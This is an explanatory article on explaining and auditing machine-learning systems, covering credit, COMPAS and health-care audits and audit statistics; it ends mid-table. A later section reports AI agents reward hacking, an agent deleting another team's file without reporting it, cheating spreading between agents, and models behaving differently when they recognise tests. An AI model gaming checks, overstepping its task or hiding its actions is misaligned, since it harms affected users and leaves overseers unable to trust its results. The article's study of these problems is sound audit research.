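# Explaining machine-learning systems through audits, data descriptions and system overviews

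## What it means to explain a system without explaining its decisions

A machine-learning system makes decisions, or helps people make them, with a formula that a computer worked out from past examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort job candidates, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested. The formula often combines too many inputs for anyone to follow by reading it, and many researchers have responded by looking for ways to explain single decisions. Other methods describe the system instead. Outsiders can test how it behaves, and its developers can describe the data it learned from and write an overview of what it is for, how they built it and how well it works. A reader can learn a good deal about a system in these ways without learning why it treated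 any one person as it did.

Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan after a model scores her application. She could ask why it refused her, how it decides on applications in general, or whether its way of deciding is acceptable. These questions call for different evidence. To explain why it refused her, the lender has to find what in her application produced the low score. Perhaps her debts were high for her income, and she would have passed with smaller debts. To explain how it decides in general, the lender can give every applicant the same answer, covering the facts it collects, the event the model predicts, the past loans the model learned from and the score an applicant needs. Whether its way of deciding is acceptable depends on an outside standard, such as discrimination law, and usually on evidence about many applicants. Only the question about her own refusal needs an individual explanation,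 meaning an account of why the model gave one particular output.

An accurate explanation of a decision can leave open whether the system that made it is acceptable. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, imagines a credit model that has learned to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which correlates with income and therefore with repayment. The lender could accurately tell a rejected borrower that her clothes had lowered her score. Kroll thinks reviewers should still reject the model, because wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy.

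An invented numerical example makes the difference between the questions clearer. A lender's model scores 10,000 applicants from two groups, A and B, and the lender approves those whose scores pass a cut-off.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 4,800 | 3,200 | 60% |
| B | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | 45% |
| Both | 10,000 | 5,700 | 4,300 | 57% |

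If the lender sent each of the 4,300 refused applicants a letter correctly explaining her refusal, none of them could tell from it that group B's approval rate was 15 percentage points lower. Even someone who collected every letter could not, because the 5,700 approved applicants would not have received one. The 1,100 refused applicants in group B, in turn, could not learn from the approval rates why they were refused or what they could change. The rates also don't show what caused the gap. Members of group B might have lower incomes on average, or the model might underrate those who would repay, and either explanation would fit the same two percentages.

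### Models, systems and explanations

The model is the learned function that turns inputs into outputs. The lender's model takes facts from the application form and the applicant's credit file and produces a risk score. The system is the model together with the data, rules, people and procedures that turn its output into a decision. It includes the cut-off, and would also include an employee who reviewed borderline cases. If the lender raised the cut-off, it would refuse more people even though the model had not changed. If the employee refused an applicant despite a good score, explaining how the model reached that score would not explain the refusal.

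A simplified model needs no special technique to explain it, because its developers keep it small or structured enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. For example, a credit scorecard might give 30 points for a steady job and subtract 20 for each missed payment, so a refused applicant can add up her own points. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be based on models of this kind.

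When nobody can follow a model directly, people can use post hoc explanations, which are computed after training. A program might make many small changes to the woman's income and debts, record how the score moves, and fit a simple formula to the results. Edwards and Veale call this a model of a model in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), a study of explanation rights in European data protection law. They point out that it works from outside the model, so a company may not have to disclose trade secrets to provide it. Its weakness is fidelity, which is how closely the simple formula reproduces what the complex model does. Simplifying smooths over unusual cases, and Edwards and Veale suspect that people with unusual records are the most likely to ask for an explanation, though they knew of no empirical research on this.

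### Understanding by design and by behaviour

People can understand a system as a whole from two sorts of evidence, which Kroll names using terms from formal logic. An intensional definition gives a rule for what belongs to a collection, such as "the even numbers between 1 and 9", while an extensional definition lists the members, in this case 2, 4, 6 and 8. Similarly, people understand a system intensionally when they know what its makers designed it to do, how they went about it, and why they preferred that design to others. They understand it extensionally when they know its inputs, its outputs and the outcomes that follow.

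At the lender, intensional understanding might come from a memo explaining why staff chose to predict default within two years rather than one or five. Kroll recommends that reviewers ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, why they rejected them, and how anyone knows that the working system meets the requirements. The table of approvals gives extensional understanding by recording what happened to 10,000 people, and a reader can use it without reading the memo.

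Kroll wants reviewers to have both records of a system's design and measurements of its behaviour. He writes that design records almost always exist but generally do not reach the reviewers who need them, and that designers have trouble foreseeing how a system will interact with the world. Measuring behaviour helps with both problems, but it may not uncover the mechanism, and a reviewer who finds a disparity may still choose a bad remedy. Kroll gives the example of a lender that scores a minority group lower than its real credit risk warrants, then raises the whole group's scores to compensate. If creditworthy members of the group do not resemble creditworthy members of the majority, the higher scores may go to people who cannot repay, and defaults in the group may rise.

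Kroll's distinction differs from the one between individual and general explanation. US credit law gives a refused borrower a right to notice of the decision, which helps her check it for errors, and Kroll counts this review of one person's inputs and outputs as extensional too. But he would base regulation on general knowledge of a system, above all the assumptions and choices behind it, rather than on an explanation for each output.

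### Explanations of the model and explanations for the person

Edwards and Veale draw their line by scope. A model-centric explanation gives broad information about a model and does not depend on any one decision or input, so everyone who asks receives the same. They put five kinds of content under it:

- setup information: the intentions behind the modelling, the family of model (a neural network, for instance) and the settings that developers chose before training;
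- training metadata: statistics and descriptions of the training data, where the data came from, and the outputs that the model predicts;
- performance metrics: the model's success on data it has not seen before, with separate figures for important subcategories;
- estimated global logics: simplified, averaged accounts of how inputs become outputs, such as a score for the importance of each variable;
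- process information: how developers trained and tested the model and screened it for undesirable properties.

The lender could supply all of this without discussing any individual application. The estimated global logic fits the list slightly less well than the other items because it is a post hoc explanation, though of the whole model instead of one output. Edwards and Veale note that it is also incomplete by definition, since an account that gave the same results as the complex model could replace that model. The estimated logic might rank debt as the most important variable across all applicants even if a short credit history had decided the woman's case.

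A subject-centric explanation starts from one record, real or made up. The woman could ask what change in her data would have altered the result, which records in the training data most resemble hers, or what sort of people received similar treatment. She could also ask how confident the lender is in her result and whether the model errs more often with people like her. Knowing what change would have altered the result comes closest to knowing the reason for it, while knowing about errors only helps her judge how far to trust the score. Subject-centric explanation is therefore broader than individual explanation.

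One of Edwards and Veale's diagrams shows how a question about a person can turn into a question about the model. It plots applicants, perhaps for a financial product, by two variables, with a boundary separating accepted from rejected applicants. One rejected applicant mainly needs a higher value on one variable. Another falls in a pocket of rejections and could be accepted by raising or lowering either variable. That answer is correct, but Edwards and Veale call it unsatisfying because he is likely to wonder why the model has such pockets. Model-centric information, by contrast, contains little that fits one person's case, and they doubt that it would often give individuals the "meaningful information" promised in European law. They also warn against expecting transparency to deliver a remedy.

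### Process and outcome

British organisations have a more practical scheme in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that the data protection regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. One part of it, *What goes into an explanation?*, separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a specific decision. It names six types of explanation and divides each in the same way.

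| Type | Process-based content | Outcome-based content |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation chose an interpretable enough model and arranged to extract reasons from it | Which factors produced this result, in everyday language |
| Responsibility | Who answers for each stage of design and use | How to ask for a human review, and whom to contact |
| Data | Sources, quality and representativeness of the training and test data | Which data went into this decision |
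| Fairness | Steps against bias, and the results of fairness tests | How similar people fared |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and how the organisation checks them | Assurance that the system ran properly this time, with the uncertainty of its results |
| Impact | Expected effects on individuals and society, and plans to monitor them | What the decision means for this person, and what might have changed it |

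An organisation can give the process-based half of all six types without explaining any individual decision. It can also give the outcome-based half for responsibility, because providing a contact address does not require explaining the score; the ICO describes this type as, strictly, "entirely process-based". Much of the outcome-based content on data and safety also consists of facts about a case rather than reasons for its result. Fairness and impact are harder to classify. To tell the woman whether a similar person of another ethnicity would have received the loan, the lender has to run an altered copy of her record through the model, which is already a way of probing her individual result. Rationale is the only type whose outcome-based half is mainly individual explanation. Without that half, an applicant would learn only that the lender has procedures for finding reasons.

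The guidance dates from May 2020, according to Hackston (2021) in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*. It sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, as the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* explains. The regulator put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. On 30 September 2026 a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance survived this change. In October the regulator said it was building on existing guidance that included it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. A planned code on AI and automated decision-making will have more legal weight. Regulations in force since 12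 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare this code, according to dig.watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still described the code as future work.

### Audits, data descriptions and system overviews

The ICO tells organisations to consider who will receive an explanation. It names auditors and external reviewers as an audience, along with the staff who use a system and the people it affects. General explanations come in several forms partly because they have these different audiences.

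An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour, records or controls against a stated question or standard. An auditor might ask whether the lender gives applicants in groups A and B the same chance of a loan when they are equally likely to repay. In an outside audit, the auditors work without the owner's help and have only the system's inputs and outputs. Journalists or academics, for example, might send the lender pairs of test applications that differ in one respect. In a cooperative audit, the lender supplies data, records or internal access. Figures for all 10,000 applicants would normally require a cooperative audit, because only the lender has the full list. Regulators, courts and campaigners read audits, as do managers who want to know what their own system is doing.

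A data description is a written or computed account of what a model's training dataset contains, where it came from and how people labelled it. The people who collected the data are best placed to write it, and software can add counts, such as the share of records from each group. Developers read it when deciding whether to use the dataset, and reviewers read it when looking for the source of a fault. The lender's data description might show that the model learned only from people to whom the lender had granted loans. A careful reader would conclude that the data contain no evidence of whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

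A system overview explains what a system is for, how its developers built it, how well it performs and where it should not be used. Developers write overviews, often called model cards or system cards, for organisations that may buy the system, staff who will work with it, officials and sometimes the public. The lender's overview might report that the developers tested the model on personal loans but never on mortgages. Much of an overview repeats performance figures from the developers' own tests and an existing description of the data, so it will also repeat any mistakes in them.

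## Testing a system from the outside

Outside auditors can obtain a system's inputs and outputs by using it themselves, by requesting public records or by asking its users. To audit the system, they choose a claim to test, choose or construct inputs, collect outputs, compute a measure and then state the uncertainty.

### From a claim to a set of results

The claim an audit tests has to be narrow enough for evidence to count against it. "The lender is fair" is too vague, but an auditor can test whether the lender approves the same share of applicants from groups A and B, or whether it treats two applicants alike if they differ only in their group. A lender could pass either test and fail the other. Auditors should also write the claim down before they see any results, because someone who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of reporting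 at least one gap that does not exist.

In a paired test, the auditor creates inputs that differ in only one attribute and compares the outputs. Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on software. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names common among white Americans drew about 50% more replies than those with names common among Black Americans.

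An auditor of the lender might enter 200 pairs of invented borrowers into its online quote tool, since lying on a real loan application can be a crime. The borrowers in each pair have the same income, debts and credit history, and differ only in their group. Suppose the tool approves only the group A borrower in 20 pairs, only the group B borrower in 6, and makes the same decision for both borrowers in each of the other 174. Group A's approval rate is then 7 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points. The method used to compute this interval captures the true value in 95% of samples. Because the paired borrowers are otherwise identical, the auditor can attribute the gap to their group.

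Paired tests can miss a gap, however. If the lender never asks about an applicant's group but uses her postcode, and the two groups live in different places, changing only the group won't change the decision. To find that gap, the auditor has to collect real outputs, which are records of what the system did with actual applicants, such as the lender's 10,000 decisions. These include the effects of postcode and everything else that differs between the groups, so they show the whole gap but not its cause.

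Users can also donate data, for instance by forwarding their decision letters or installing a browser extension that copies what a website shows them. Donations help most when outputs depend on a person's long history with the system, which an auditor would find hard to invent. But donors are volunteers. If anger makes refused applicants more likely than approved ones to send in their letters, the approval rate among the letters will be too low, and collecting more letters in the same way will not correct it.

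### Measuring the lender's gap

The simplest measure of the lender's gap is the difference between the approval rates, 15 percentage points. Auditors of hiring systems often use the impact ratio instead, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. New York City's hiring-audit law also uses this ratio. For group B, it is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact. The lender's ratio is below that threshold, although the guidelines were written for employment, not credit.

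The impact ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approved 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio for approvals would be 0.92, well above the threshold, even though the lender refused members of group B five times as often.

An outside auditor would rarely have all 10,000 decisions. Suppose she has a random sample of 200 applicants from each group and happens to find the same rates, 60% and 45%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample to the next, is

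√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% interval is the 15-point gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 to 25 points. The auditor can be fairly sure that there is a gap, but not of its size. With 50 applicants per group, the standard error would double and the interval would run from about −4 to 34 points. Because that interval includes zero, she could not rule out that the lender approves both groups at the same rate. She could not conclude that the rates are equal either, since a 30-point gap would fit her sample as well as no gap would.

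Even with the larger sample of 200 applicants per group, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.91. The auditor could confidently report a gap, but not that the ratio is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

### When every test passes

Some claims concern failures that should almost never happen, such as the lender's system approving a loan to a child. An auditor might enter many applications from invented 16-year-olds and see the system refuse them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. She would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

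The bound applies only to inputs like those the auditor tested, because *p* is the failure rate in the population she sampled. If all 300 applications gave the date of birth in the same format, the result does not cover forms that leave the date blank. Rare cases within the population cause a similar problem. If only three of the 300 applications came through a broker, three passes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% for brokers' applications.

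Kroll points out that engineers in fields such as aviation often start from properties that must always hold. For example, when a pilot moves a control, the aircraft's control surfaces must respond. A single failed test disproves such a property, but passed tests cannot prove it unless they cover every possible input, which is not feasible for most machine-learning systems.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known outside audits, tested commercial software that labels the face in a photograph as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test photographs hid errors on darker-skinned women. In one US government collection of 500 public figures, only 4.4%, or about 22 people, were darker-skinned women, too few to measure their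 error rate precisely.

The researchers built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations near the two ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist gave each face its final label on a six-point skin scale, and the researchers divided the six types into three lighter and three darker ones. About 21% of the people in the collection were darker-skinned women.

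The products labelled 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly. Most of the errors were on darker-skinned women, for whom the worst product had an error rate of 34.7%. No product's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Chance cannot explain a difference this large, because the collection had about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 40% around the 34.7% rate. The pattern also held among the South African members alone, so poorer photographs from some countries do not explain it. The portraits were easy to label because they were evenly lit and faced the camera, so the audit gives little idea of how the products would do with street photographs.

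In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

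The contrast suggests that naming the companies made a difference, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three named companies and two others. The retest also used the same portraits, which by then anyone could download. A company could have tuned its product to these or very similar faces, so the improvement may have been smaller for other people.

### The COMPAS dispute

An audit of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, led to a dispute over which kind of error mattered more. *Gender Shades* had not raised that question because its errors all followed the same pattern. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) published the audit as *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014,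 then searched public records for new offences over the following two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated a score of 5 or more, which the developer calls medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
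| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low one. Replying for the developer, Northpointe, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) argued in *COMPAS Risk Scales* that the last row was the right test, because a judge needs to know what a score implies about the defendant in court. On that test, a medium or high score implied roughly the same risk for both groups.

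Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can generally not satisfy both sides. Their argument starts from calibration. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30% of the people with a risk score of 30% go on to reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The average score in a group then equals the group's base rate *p*, the share of its members who reoffend. Now suppose that the score also errs equally in both groups, in the sense that reoffenders have the same average score *y* in each group and everyone else has the same average score *x*. A group's overall average is a mixture of the two:

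*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*, and therefore *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the base rates differ, *p*/(1 − *p*) differs too. The same *x* and *y* can then fit both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. An imperfect score for groups with different base rates must therefore either be miscalibrated or have unequal errors.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for scores with a cut-off, like the one ProPublica used. Write *v* for the share of flagged people who reoffend and *m* for the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags, is then

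*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

In the Broward County figures, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If *v* had been 60% and *m* 35% in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been 46% and 28%. Equalising them would require *v* or *m* to differ between the groups. Whether to do so depends on which mistakes do more harm and who should bear them, and further measurement of the score cannot settle that choice.

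Two months after ProPublica published its findings, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could keep consulting COMPAS scores at sentencing if they received written warnings about the score's limits, including one that mentioned studies questioning how the score classified minority offenders. ProPublica also published its data, which let others check its work. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied their two-year limit incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive rates.

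ProPublica's and Northpointe's analyses both relied on official records of new offences, which omit people who offend without getting caught. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the base rates are also wrong, and a score could look calibrated while overstating the risk that Black defendants pose.

### A health-care model that predicted cost

US health systems used a model to choose patients for extra care, such as closer attention from nurses, and the problem was the outcome that stood in for the real concern. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital supplied the records, so the audit was partly cooperative, but the main comparison needed only scores and medical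 outcomes and no help from the developer.

The researchers compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify. The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the proportion of automatically identified patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

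The researchers traced the gap to the developer's decision to train the model to predict the cost of a patient's care. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less per Black patient than per equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The model predicted costs accurately for both groups, so an auditor who compared its scores only with later costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were.

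After the researchers contacted the developer, it confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the developer then worked together on a version that predicted both health and cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%.

### Language models, rankings and agents

Auditors have since applied the same methods to newer systems. Language models, which produce text in response to text, suit paired tests especially well because an auditor can send them thousands of altered documents at little cost. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and gave Black men lower scores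 than other similarly qualified candidates. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chances of passing a typical hiring cut-off by one to three percentage points. Only a large audit can find gaps this small. If about half of all candidates pass, an auditor needs about 4,800 candidates in each group for the 95% confidence interval around a two-point gap to exclude zero.

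Ranking systems, which choose the order of posts or search results, are harder to test with invented inputs because they respond to what each user has done before. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used data donated by about 800 people who used Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the posts that Twitter's ranking put first for each person and the newest posts from the accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Comparing two lists for the same user removes the effect of differences between users, though the volunteers may not have resembled Twitter's other users.

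Other recent audits test behavior. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Agents sometimes cheat by passing the check on their work without doing the work as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan, which launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

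The results for 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among newer Google models, the results were 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This avoids the weakness of the *Gender Shades* retest, but outsiders cannot read every scenario and judge for themselves whether the agent's conduct counts as cheating.

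The number of scenarios limits the precision of these figures more than the number of runs does. Five runs of one scenario are not independent tests, because an agent that behaves well in the first will probably behave well in the others. If the repeats added no information, an agent that passed every run of all 25 scenarios could still fail in up to about 12% of similar new ones. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for this to matter, but small differences near the top of the ranking may not appear in a new set of scenarios.

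Auditors usually rely on human readers or another language model to recognise cheating, and either can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can automatically register when an agent takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable for the planted opportunities, although agents may also find others that nobody planted.

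Cheating can also distort audits of ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it has found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. An agent that exploits a flaw in a difficult task may seem to have a skill it lacks, so auditors have to examine how the agent succeeded as well as how often.

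### What outside tests leave open

Outside tests seldom identify causes. The *Gender Shades* error rates could have come from a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data or from cameras, whose default settings favour lighter skin. These causes call for different remedies. Obermeyer and colleagues could name a cause because they knew what the developer had trained the model to predict. With only scores and diagnoses, they would have found the disparity but had to guess its cause.

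Even a careful auditor may leave important conditions untested because she doesn't know they matter. Most tests of AI agents examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after they saw a teammate cheat, and the rate reached 94% when they saw that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An auditor who found a low rate of cheating in single agents could not have predicted this from that result.

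The choice of scenarios can also change how models compare. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Gray Swan results, gives a cheating rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, two Anthropic models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of tasks, which is still in development. The blogger calls these results very tentative. Both tests could be right, but a buyer choosing between the two models would reach different conclusions from them.

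Results also go out of date when the developer changes the system. By August 2018, the original *Gender Shades* figures no longer described the three companies' current products. The lender could retrain its model or move its cut-off the day after an audit, and the auditor might never find out. Outside auditors should therefore record the date and, where possible, the version of the system, and someone should repeat the audit after each important change.

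AI agents may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A credit model cannot recognise an auditor's application as a test unless someone has built in a way to do so, but language models process the whole situation, and their output often states that it looks like a test. UK AISI warns that a model which recognises an evaluation may change its behaviour, making the results less reliable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, in the simulated role of research assistant at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. It also examined how well the models could tell such tests from real use.

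A model that suspects it is being tested might still act as it otherwise would, so suspicion alone does not make a result wrong. Watching agents in real use would be one way to check, but this may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests of models, several properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misconduct are weakening.

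Experiments that tell a model it is being tested have had mixed results. In one scenario, peralice found that such a notice cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%, so the notice's effect may change from one version to the next. In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in an evaluation. Telling the agents what the evaluation was supposed to measure changed their success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

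Hsu and Arnesen also compared tests with real use. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and similar safety matters less well in evaluations than in comparable real situations, which is the opposite of the usual worry. A test can therefore make a system look either better or worse than it is, and an auditor who has only test results cannot tell which. Hsu and Arnesen could tell because they had records of the agents' behavior in real use, which developers hold but outside auditors usually do not.

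## Audits that depend on the developer's cooperation

Auditors can use records of past decisions, the model's internal numbers and interviews with staff to answer questions that they can't answer by testing the system from outside. But they depend on the developer for this access, and the developer may decide what they see, what they publish and whether they get access again.

### What each kind of access adds

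An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose someone had tampered with the lender's model so that it approves any request for exactly $13,742. If the lender offers any whole-dollar amount up to $50,000, an auditor who tests 300 different amounts has a 0.6% chance of including that one. Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced an output. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that the company could switch off.

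Logs and outcome data show what happened to real people. The lender's approval rates of 60% and 45% had two possible explanations: members of group B might be riskier borrowers on average, or the model might underrate them. Suppose the lender hands over every approved applicant's score and repayment record. The auditor looks at the borrowers who only just passed the cut-off and finds that 12% of those in group A defaulted, but only 6% of those in group B. The model has overstated the risk of these group B borrowers, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the model. She has to compare borrowers near the cut-off because whole-group averages can mislead. If group A included many very safe borrowers, its overall default rate would be low even if the model underrated group B.

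White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A black-box auditor needs 1,001 queries to learn how a small change in each of 1,000 inputs would move one score. An auditor with a neural network's weights can compute all 1,000 effects in a single backward pass, then use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. She can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. A language model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the information. If a short fine-tuning run makes it answer, anyone who stole the weights could get the answer the same way.

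Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for material about a system's development and use, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know that the developer had trained the health-care model to predict cost before they could explain the gap they had measured. Interviews can also supply information that nobody wrote down. The lender's staff might tell an auditor that they noticed the gap in their own model a year ago and decided to leave it, which no test of the model could show.

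Documents and interviews cannot replace testing, however, because an auditor who reads only documents may describe a system that the company planned but never built. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, since this yields evidence about the specific system, works on every kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. The paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because language models can behave differently when tested.

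Companies often resist deeper access because a competitor could profit from their weights and training methods. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights. Auditors could also work in secure rooms or under contracts that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues want auditors to always state what access they had, because a finding of no problems means little if the auditors could not check where problems were likely.

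### Audits by the company's own staff

A company can give its own employees all this access without revealing its secrets to outsiders. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for an internal audit before a product's launch, when the company can still change or abandon it. Most of the team worked at Google, and they borrowed methods from aviation, medicine and finance.

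| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for, whom it might affect and which principles it should meet | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and list possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview findings, history of the design |
| Artifact collection | Gather the technical documents and have staff write any that are missing | Checklist, model card, description of the training data |
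| Testing | Try to produce the failures that earlier stages identified | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to change | Plan for reducing risks, summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how a design could fail and what would follow. Raji and colleagues apply it to two hypothetical products, one of which screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could end in a child's death, so the auditors know which errors matter before they start testing.

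The other product is an apparently harmless photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors realise that it may exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different smiling habits. They then learn from the description of the training photographs that about 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger, so they should also test the booth on older customers.

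Internal auditors mainly report to their employer, so outsiders have less reason to trust a favourable result. The standard is also weak. Raji and colleagues measure products against the company's own declared principles. They regard these as a substitute until firmer standards exist, and acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. An auditor would struggle to fail a company that promised only "responsible innovation". The audit's documents are still useful, because an independent auditor can later check them against the product.

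### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They focus on frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Since one audit may last three weeks and another three years, they propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence each audit deserves.

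| Level | Typical length | Access | What an auditor might conclude | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
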